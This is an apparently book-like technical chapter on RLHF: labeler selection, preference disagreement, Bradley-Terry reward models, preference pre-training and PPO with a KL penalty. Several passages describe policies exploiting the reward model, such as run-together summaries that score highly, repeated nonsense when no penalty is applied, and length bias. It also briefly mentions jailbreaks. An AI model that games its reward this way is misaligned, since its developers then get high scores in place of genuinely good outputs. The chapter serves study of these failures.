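Few people made these choices, and only some of them answered demographic surveys. Of the 21 labelers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% said they were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, and 19 answered their survey. Of these respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. In each survey, one respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

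The customers' prompts for InstructGPT could be sexual, violent or political, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who would recognise sensitive material and respond to it well. Their screening test had four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared their answers with their own. The rough cutoff was 75% agreement.
- Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts, again with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers.
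- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers marked these from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.
- Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to assemble a team with broad coverage.

The last part favoured variety, but the first two favoured people who already agreed with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. Such guidance can affect the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. For example, InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with clear answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows.

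In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues stated that the model reflected the preferences of the researchers and of their labelers, who were paid and worked under instructions. It also reflected what OpenAI's customers thought worth asking, which might differ from what those customers' own users wanted. For most of the project, the customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Labelers had to guess each customer's intention from the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences and, like Askell and colleagues, considered it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences.

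The InstructGPT researchers tested whether the model had learned only the preferences of the labelers who trained it. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. In another test, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups and trained preference models on four of them. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

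These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT's advantage depended on a few individuals' habits, but they are much weaker evidence about people in general. The held-out labelers came from the same two sources as the training labelers, Upwork and Scale AI, and the researchers had selected all the labelers in the other test's five groups. If people who do this kind of work share a preference that others do not, neither test would detect it. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on requests about which people disagree.

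### Disagreement that is not error

Most comparisons in the 2021 datasets had only one labeler, so the data usually can't show whether a choice was a slip or a view that many people would reject. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in response style, rather than random error. If a request for "a summary" doesn't state a length, one labeler may reasonably prefer two sentences and another a page.

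Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two people judging each pair. Each person chose between the two responses, with the option of no preference, and at another time rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The two judges made the same choice 59% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.40 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Preferences worked out from the ratings matched 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38.

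They therefore found no evidence for one of OpenAI's reasons for using comparisons, which was that they give better data than ratings. Their instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined and each judge rated only 80 responses, so the experiment did not test the drift that Ziegler and colleagues had seen over a long training run. It did show that the form of the question matters, since the same person's ratings and direct choice agreed only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused the sharpest disagreement also mostly differed between the two formats, so few pairs were inherently ambiguous.

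People may not hold the stable preferences that comparisons are meant to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which one person rated responses to two similar prompts. One of its datasets is PRISM, which records the preferences of about 1,500 people from 75 countries. The typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. Some differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but the inconsistency was not limited to a few careless participants.

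Hiring experts does not necessarily remove disagreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists judged whether AI responses were appropriate as therapy and failed to reach a reliable consensus because their professional frameworks and values conflicted. More training might help labelers notice invented facts, but it would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

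The choice of labelers therefore affects the model as well as the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research from the same year which found that a model's behaviour can change with the demographic make-up of its labelers, the rating scale they use, and how developers handle their disagreements. In 2021, developers handled most disagreements by training a preference model to give each response a single score.

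## Training the preference model

A preference model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace it with a layer that turns the same state into a single number. They feed in a prompt followed by a response and read the number at the final token, once the network has processed the whole text. The other parameters start with the values they had in the language model, so the preference model begins with what the network learned about words and facts in pretraining.

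Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summarising model and added a layer with random initial parameters. These parameters and the order of the training data affected the results, so they tried three to ten random seeds and kept the best model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly for question answering. They described this choice as largely historical and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised model.

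### From choices to scores

Labelers supply choices and the model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so only the difference between the scores matters. The odds of choosing A, P/(1 − P), are e^(r_A − r_B). Under the model's assumptions, the score difference r_A − r_B is therefore the log odds that a person chooses A.

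Developers look for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If r_good is the score of the response the labeler chose and r_bad is the score of the other, the choice had a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss:

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Suppose the preference model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler will choose the first answer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler chooses the second. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. In this example, the unexpected choice therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as the expected one. A comparison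 that the model already correctly predicts with near certainty hardly changes the model.

Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. After training, OpenAI's researchers set one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Differences between scores mean the same thing after the shift. For example, the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues filtered out of their training data scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, which lowers the odds of a labeler choosing them by a factor of about e^0.5, or 1.6.

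The preference model gives each response a single score, so it can only represent preferences that put responses in a consistent order. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a score gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model must predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time. If most people chose C over A, no set of scores could fit all three results.

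Askell and colleagues tested the predicted probabilities on summaries held out of training. All their preference models except the smallest were very well calibrated, so when a model predicted a 73% preference for a summary, people chose it about 73% of the time. This supports reading score gaps as log odds for text similar to the training data. The same loss remains standard, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues used it to train their own preference models in *RewardBench 2* (2025).

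### Many pairs from one ranking

Each InstructGPT ranking produced up to 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues found that they could not treat these as independent examples. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs and could influence eight separate updates. A single pass through the data was then enough to make the model overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

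They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each response once, and the loss is the average over all the pairs:

L = (1/M) Σ log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Here M is the number of pairs in the ranking. All 36 comparisons now contribute to the same update, and the model scores only nine responses, whereas 36 separate pairs would require 72 scorings. Dividing by M gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, even though the ranking of nine contains six times as many pairs.

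With this change, the model no longer overfitted in one pass through the data, and it was much more accurate on unseen comparisons. Each batch held 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by as much as 50% made little difference, but a second pass still caused obvious overfitting. Training for one pass became accepted practice, though Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that more passes can help.

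Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter preference model to train InstructGPT policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter preference model could reach a lower loss on unseen comparisons, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because the preference model also supplied the initial parameters for the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict rewards. A larger preference model and value function would also have greatly increased the computation that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally good policies. Using the same preference model throughout also made the policies easier to compare.

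### What more labels and larger models add

Stiennon and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the amount of data and model size. They trained seven preference models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and measured accuracy as how often a model gave the higher score to the summary a labeler had chosen. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds a little over three points but requires 56,000 more human judgements, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about eleven points.

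Accuracy cannot approach 100%, because labelers often disagree with one another. When both summaries came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter preference model predicted a labeler's choice correctly 71% of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 69% of the time. The preference model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

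The same preference model did less well when both summaries came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and these are the summaries that matter most for further training. It agreed with labelers on 62% of these pairs, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed on only 57%. The pairs were hard for labelers too, who agreed with each other about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of six points. The preference model was still more useful than ROUGE, the word-overlap measure it replaced, which did no better than chance on these pairs.

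Later evidence suggests that the benefit of size levels off for this design. The 2026 paper *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares preference models that output one number with generative ones, which write a judgement. The single-number models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from scaling to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The training data and tests differed from those of 2020, so the two sets of results are compatible, but they give little reason to expect another 1.8 points from every further doubling.

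### Ranked and binary tasks

Askell and colleagues compared preference models with imitators on nine tasks. To choose between two answers with an imitator, they calculated the average log probability it gave to each answer's tokens and picked the answer with the higher average. With a preference model, they picked the answer with the higher score.

Preference models did much better than imitators on the three tasks that the researchers called "ranked", in which quality comes in degrees. One used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published. In another, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an event. In the third, it chooses which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

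The other six tasks were "binary", with answers either right or wrong. Four concerned moral judgements, such as whether an action is acceptable, and one, Lambada, asked for the missing last word of a passage. For the sixth, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public code that came with tests. They deleted the body of each function, had language models write new versions, ran the tests and paired versions that passed with versions that failed. They left out the original human code because a preference model might have learned to recognise human writing rather than correct code. Preference models and imitators did about equally well on the binary tasks.

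This fits the researchers' view that imitation learning is limited by a tradeoff between training on a few excellent examples and training on many mediocre ones. When every correct answer is equally good, the model can train on all of them.

There are some reasons for caution about the binary result. The imitation models had already trained on a great deal of Python, which gave them an unusually good start on the code task. Askell and colleagues suggested this might be why their result differed from recent experiments on mathematics problems, although those experiments also used thousands of times less data. They also trained every preference model on pairs of answers so that they could use one design for all tasks, but acknowledged that for binary tasks it would be better to predict whether each answer is correct. The boundary between binary and other tasks is also blurred, since code either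 passes or fails its tests but can also be more or less clear.

The code experiment exposed another weakness. The researchers generated 100 versions of each function, drew groups of increasing size from them, and checked how often the highest-scoring version in a group was correct. If the scores were reliable, a larger group would always help. For some preference models, the success rate fell once the groups passed a certain size, because a larger group is also more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score.

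### Pre-training on public votes

Paid comparisons are expensive, and most of the datasets that Askell and colleagues wanted to use contained only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. The internet contains millions of cases in which people have ranked one text above another. Preference model pre-training (PMP) uses these first, as an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and training on the small dataset. Askell and colleagues prepared pairs from three sources:

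- **Stack Exchange**, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who had asked the question accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scored 4, and another answer with 3 upvotes scored 2. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores.
- **Reddit** supplied 1.1 million pairs. Each pair was a post with two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the comment with more upvotes counted as better.
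- **Wikipedia** supplied 1.4 million pairs, taken from edits that editors had made to undo suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalised text.

The researchers trained preference models on each of the three sources and on a mixture of them that was about 70% Stack Exchange data. After one pass through this data, they trained the models on the smaller datasets, including the summary comparisons, HellaSwag and the ethics tasks.

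The mixture helped most when there were few pairs from the final task. With only 500, it significantly improved models larger than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, though less. The sources did not have to resemble the final task, since votes on Stack Exchange answers made models better at judging summaries.

Two changes to the training made PMP work better. The researchers added the ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text of each pair:

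L_total = L_PM + L_LM

L_PM is the preference loss, and L_LM is the language-modelling loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the better text's tokens. With the preference loss alone, PMP helped when the final dataset was very small, but with more data it left models worse than those that had skipped it. The language-modelling loss alone made almost no difference, but using both losses helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only to rank pairs learns superficial features that often predict votes, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that training it to predict the text as well forces it to use more meaningful features.

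They also added a special token to the end of each text and read the score at that token. Without it, the model has to score a text that might continue, and a few more words could reverse the meaning. The token improved accuracy both with and without PMP.

### Why the cruder labels transferred better

The most surprising result concerned the form of the public data. The researchers converted each ranked pair into two binary ones by writing "GOOD" or "BAD" in front of the texts. If A was better than B, the model had to score A marked "GOOD" above A marked "BAD", and B marked "BAD" above B marked "GOOD". Both sides of each new pair contain the same text, so the model learns to recognise good and bad texts without having to place A and B on a common scale.

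Binary pre-training discards some of the ranking but gave better results than ranked pre-training. Models were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate with 500 pairs from the final task, and about 2 points more accurate with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggested that a model trained on ranked votes learns detailed preferences, such as those of Stack Exchange users, and has to unlearn them when the final task ranks texts differently. They suggested that binary pre-training helps because it leaves the model less to unlearn.

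They tested this idea with artificial data. They took 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, and ranked them at random. Each text was one symbol repeated several times, and in a pair of texts, the one with the higher-ranked symbol was better. Then they made four scrambled versions of the ranking by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. They also made a binary version, which only recorded whether a symbol was in the top or bottom half of the original ranking. They pre-trained one model on each of the five versions, then trained all five models on the original ranking.

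The more scrambled the order used in pre-training was, the more examples a model needed to learn the original order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pre-training was worse than none. Pre-training on binary labels worked about as well as pre-training on the order with 40 swaps. This fits the explanation that a ranking that closely matches the final task is the best preparation, but binary labels are safer when developers don't know how well their rankings match, and they seldom have a close match. The test could not measure how far the order on Stack Exchange differs from labelers' ranking of summaries, so it makes the explanation plausible without confirming it for real text.

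The researchers also tried pairs that needed no votes, in which the better text was a well-rated Reddit comment and the worse one was written by a language model. Training on these pairs prepared the preference model better for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, but gave mixed results on the ethics tasks. HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries were written by models, so part of the benefit may have come from learning to recognise a model's writing.

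### What the scores rewarded

Stiennon and colleagues tested which features of a text two of their preference models used, because accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show this. They made pairs in which one text was clearly meant to be better and counted how often each model scored it higher.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | The same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
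| The post's title | The title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| The first three sentences of the post | The same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| A summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary with "What should I do?" at the end | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The models were very good at detecting when a summary confused who had done what to whom, even though the correct and confused versions contain almost the same words and a measure that only counts shared words would hardly separate them. But the larger model gave the higher score to a title repeated twice in about 42% of cases, and did much worse on this test than the smaller one. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when it ended with a pointless request for advice, an error the larger model did not make. Many of the Reddit posts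 in the training data do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to favor such requests, even in summaries of posts from a forum where people only tell stories.

In another test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. Overall, the labelers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the larger preference model scored it higher 83.7% of the time. The model was close to the labelers on average, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary longer, the model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for labelers. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for labelers.

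The bias toward longer summaries probably arose because labelers value summaries that cover more of a post, and longer ones usually do. On summaries of news articles, a rule that always picks the longer one would have agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time. The larger preference model agreed with them only slightly more often, 66.5% of the time, and it picked the longer summary slightly more often than the labelers did. Length is easy to detect and often predicts the labelers' choice, so a model can reduce its loss by relying on it even where the extra words add nothing.

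Even small edits to a summary could change the model's score. When a labeler changed "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex", the score rose by 0.69, which doubles the odds of the summary being chosen. In another summary, the writer showed a friend a picture of a tarantula and the friend smashed the writer's phone. A labeler corrected the ending from losing "a good friend" to losing "a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64 when it should have risen.

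Researchers now test preference models on large public benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five, including one that tests whether a model still picks the better response when length, formatting and style vary. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested on it had 8 billion parameters and gave each response a single score, much like the models of 2021. It scored 84.1% overall and over 96% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", which a program can check exactly.

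A preference model that scores well on a benchmark may still produce a poor assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Scores on *RewardBench 2* correlate better with later performance, but Malik and colleagues found that the results can still be much worse if the preference model and the policy come from different families of language models.

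### One score for people who disagree

All these tests assume that one response is better. Stiennon and colleagues also published a harder case, in which labelers compared two summaries of a woman's account of her worries. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, whom she is afraid of offending by crying. Summary A includes doubts about trying on dresses that she never expressed, but it also mentions her problems with her bridesmaids. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. Neither group was careless, and the researchers had picked this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage.

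Suppose many labelers compare two responses, A and B, and 60% choose A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is also 60%, which requires a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every labeler slightly preferred A and wavered from day to day, or if 60% strongly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B. The preference model can't distinguish these cases because its input doesn't include who made each choice. A policy that simply maximises the score ignores the size of the gap and always gives A, so in the second case 40% of people always get the response they dislike.

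Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns in general. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the preference model's input "hidden context", such as the labeler's identity, their mood or the question they were answering. In Anthropic's data, for example, some workers chose the more helpful response and others judged harm. When a model is trained on both sets together, its input doesn't include which question the worker was answering.

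Their example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. For the rest, knowing about the grant may decide whether they can afford to study. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit when the assistant leaves the grant out, and 20% gain 10 units when the assistant mentions it. Mentioning it is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the preference model scores that response 1.39 higher. Each comparison records which response a person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

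Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. With more than two responses, the top-ranked one is therefore not always the majority's favourite. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any set of scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, so in practice the ranking only tends to follow the Borda count.

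Suppose 55% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 72.5%, so B gets the highest score even though most labelers prefer A. If the developers had never sampled C, A would have won. The choice of which responses to compare can change which one the preference model ranks first, even if labelers' preferences stay the same.

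Labelers can exploit this. If the 55% who like A best falsely put B last, B's average drops to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that labelers who want to influence the model have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid workers in 2021 had little reason to do this, but people with a stake in an assistant's political or commercial answers might.

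As a partial remedy, the same researchers trained preference models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response. On Anthropic's combined data, the range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around an assistant's refusals, exploit this conflict. When the researchers lowered the scores of responses with a wide range, the preference model favoured harmful answers to such requests much less often.

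A wide range can warn developers that people disagree, but it doesn't tell the assistant what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises general benchmarks for testing qualities such as correctness and helpfulness without accounting for how preferences depend on the user. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 leading preference models on 1,097 cases in which the prompts convey different preferences, and the best model picked the right response in only 49.27%. The single-number design is still in use, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests it alongside general language models that act as judges and models trained to write judgements.

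## Optimising the assistant against the preference model

With a trained preference model, developers can improve the policy without further input from labelers. They keep the preference model fixed and train the policy to write responses that score well. Training runs over many episodes, each with one prompt and one response. OpenAI and Anthropic both used PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

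### From a prompt to a reward

A training step starts with a batch of prompts, often 512. These prompts need no labels, so developers can reuse them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They ran a million episodes on 116,722 posts, going through the collection about eight and a half times. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts for 256,000 episodes. Bai and colleagues made their prompts by deleting the responses from their comparison data. A prompt could contain a long conversation, but they trained the policy to write only the next reply.

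The policy writes one response to each prompt, sampling each token from its current probabilities. The preference model then gives the finished response a single score, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each action earns one reward and has no effect on the next prompt.

Developers subtract the KL penalty from the score to get the reward:

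R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the preference model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The logarithm, measured in nats, compares the response's probability under the two models. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

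Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. Suppose their policy writes a summary of 35 tokens and gives each token about 1.5 times the probability that the reference model gives it. Each token adds about 0.4 nats, for a total of 14. The policy is then about 1.2 million times as likely as the reference model to write exactly this summary. The penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so a score of 2 becomes a reward of 1.3. Score differences are log odds, so 0.7 corresponds to odds of about two to one. The change therefore increases the reward only if the preference model predicts that labelers would choose the new summary over a typical one from the reference model more than two times in three.

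A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the penalty can be divided among the tokens. Each token receives a small deduction, or a small bonus if the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The last token also receives the preference model's score. In one summary that Huang and colleagues printed, this score was 4.50, and the other tokens received only their penalties.

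### What the penalty is for

The penalty keeps the policy exploring varied responses instead of settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the responses similar to those the preference model was trained on, since that model's scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories cheerfully, using an automatic classifier of positive reviews as the reward. Without the penalty, two separate continuations of the same passage both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". A bonus that rewarded only variety produced different nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". In their experiments with human labelers, who judged only the style of a continuation, the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

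For any β, the policy with the highest expected reward has a known form:

π_best(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. At β = 0.05, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Nobody can compute this policy directly, because that would require scoring every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues estimated its reward by sampling in a small experiment. Their PPO policies were still well short of that reward after 2 million episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

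In the 2019 experiments, runs with the same β that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, instead of fixing β, the researchers set a target divergence, such as 10 nats for cheerful stories and 6 for descriptive ones. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% at a time.

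Later projects mostly chose a fixed β by trial. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tried values from 0.01 to 0.03 and mostly used 0.02, which it reports kept the divergence in a reasonable range. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) confirms that most recent implementations have dropped the controller. It used 0.05 with smaller preference models but got better results with 0.0325 when the preference model had 70 billion parameters, perhaps because a better preference model stays reliable further from the starting point. Bai and colleagues used only 0.001. With that value, even a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by just 0.1, so the penalty can hardly have restrained their policies.

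A policy can still diverge widely if the preference model's score rises by more than the penalty. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet both runs earned a higher reward than the others even after the deduction. Their summaries ran words together without spaces, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which served as judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

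### From a reward to an update

A reward of 1.3 does not show whether the policy did well on this prompt, since some posts are easier to summarize than others. Nor does it show which of the 35 tokens helped. PPO deals with both problems by training a value function, a network that reads the prompt and the response so far and estimates the total reward still to come. If V_t is the estimate just before token t and R_t is the reward for that token, the surprise at that token is

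δ_t = R_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

The estimate after the last token is zero, because nothing more can follow. The advantage of a token, which measures how much better things went than expected once the policy had chosen it, adds up the surprises from that token onwards and gives less weight to later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Suppose a three-token response scores 1.2, ignoring the penalty, and the value function's estimates before each token were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The surprises are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' runs, the advantages are 0.67, 0.28 and 0.40. The second token lowered the estimate slightly, but it still gets some credit because the response ended better than expected. If λ were 0, each token would be judged only by the change in the estimate, which is a problem if the estimates are poor. If λ were 1, each token would get credit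 for everything that came after it, including luck.

PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Sampling is slow, so developers often want several updates from the same batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ_t between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises the average of

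min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2, with the nearest end of the range. If a token had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% does not improve the objective when the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below 8% when the advantage is negative. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a probability that has moved in the wrong direction can always move back. Probabilities can still pass these limits, since updates for other tokens change the same parameters. If developers make only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they can leave out the clipping.

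Clipping limits only how much the model changes with each batch, so it does not replace the KL penalty. A token whose probability rose by 20% with every batch would be about six times as probable after ten batches. The penalty measures the distance from the original model throughout training.

At the end of the step, developers also adjust the value function to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed. They discard the responses, and the updated policy generates new ones for the next batch.

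### Four models at once

This procedure needs four networks. The policy writes the responses, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, the preference model scores the responses and the value function estimates the expected reward. Only the policy and the value function change during training. Stiennon and colleagues used four networks of the same size, which together needed several times as much memory as the policy alone. For the largest InstructGPT policy, Ouyang and colleagues used a preference model and a value function of 6 billion parameters each, which brought the total to about 362 billion parameters, compared with 700 billion if all four networks had been the same size.

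Developers could use one fewer network by letting the policy and the value function share parameters, as in OpenAI's 2019 work. Stiennon and colleagues found that policies with a separate value function achieved clearly higher rewards than those that shared parameters. Early in training, the value function's estimates are poor and its updates are large. In a shared network, these updates partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining.

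A separate value function can also start as a copy of the preference model, which already responds to the qualities that earn a high score. The team that summarized books found that this helped learning. The copy must still learn during PPO to give a useful estimate at every token, because training a preference model affects only the score at the final token. Huang and colleagues found that the scores their preference models gave at earlier tokens were almost all negative and had no valid meaning. For one summary, they started near −5, while the actual score at the end was 0.65.

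Ziegler and colleagues hoped to merge the preference model with the policy, partly to keep the policy from outpacing the preference model and exploiting it. Several attempts failed because they had far fewer human choices than episodes. To stay good at both tasks, the merged network had to train on the same human choices so many times that it overfitted.

### Settings and pretraining updates

| Project | β | Episodes | Batch size | Passes over each batch |
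|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | 2 million | 512 | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.05 | 1 million | 512 | 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 0.02 | 256,000 | 512 | 1 |

A million episodes in batches of 512 make about 1,950 batches. The InstructGPT runs had 500, but Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each part, which gave about 4,000 updates in total. They also kept a running average of the policy's parameters, which smooths out differences between one update and the next.

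WebGPT did not fit the bandit pattern, because an episode could include dozens of browsing commands before the answer. Nakano and colleagues noticed that how the model wrote its answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than how it browsed, although writing took far fewer steps. They therefore followed each full episode with 15 short ones in which the policy wrote a new answer from the same references. This roughly halved the number of samples needed.

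The first InstructGPT policies lost some of GPT-3's ability on public tests. Ouyang and colleagues responded with a variant called PPO-ptx, which also trains the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is the usual reward, over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second is over texts z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and it rises with the probability the policy gives them. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every episode. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary PPO. Labelers liked the PPO and PPO-ptx policies about equally. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

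The pretraining term and the KL penalty both constrain the policy, but they act on different text. The penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so if those prompts seldom call for French or reading comprehension, it has no direct effect on those abilities. The pretraining term covers whatever the pretraining data contains.

### Best-of-N

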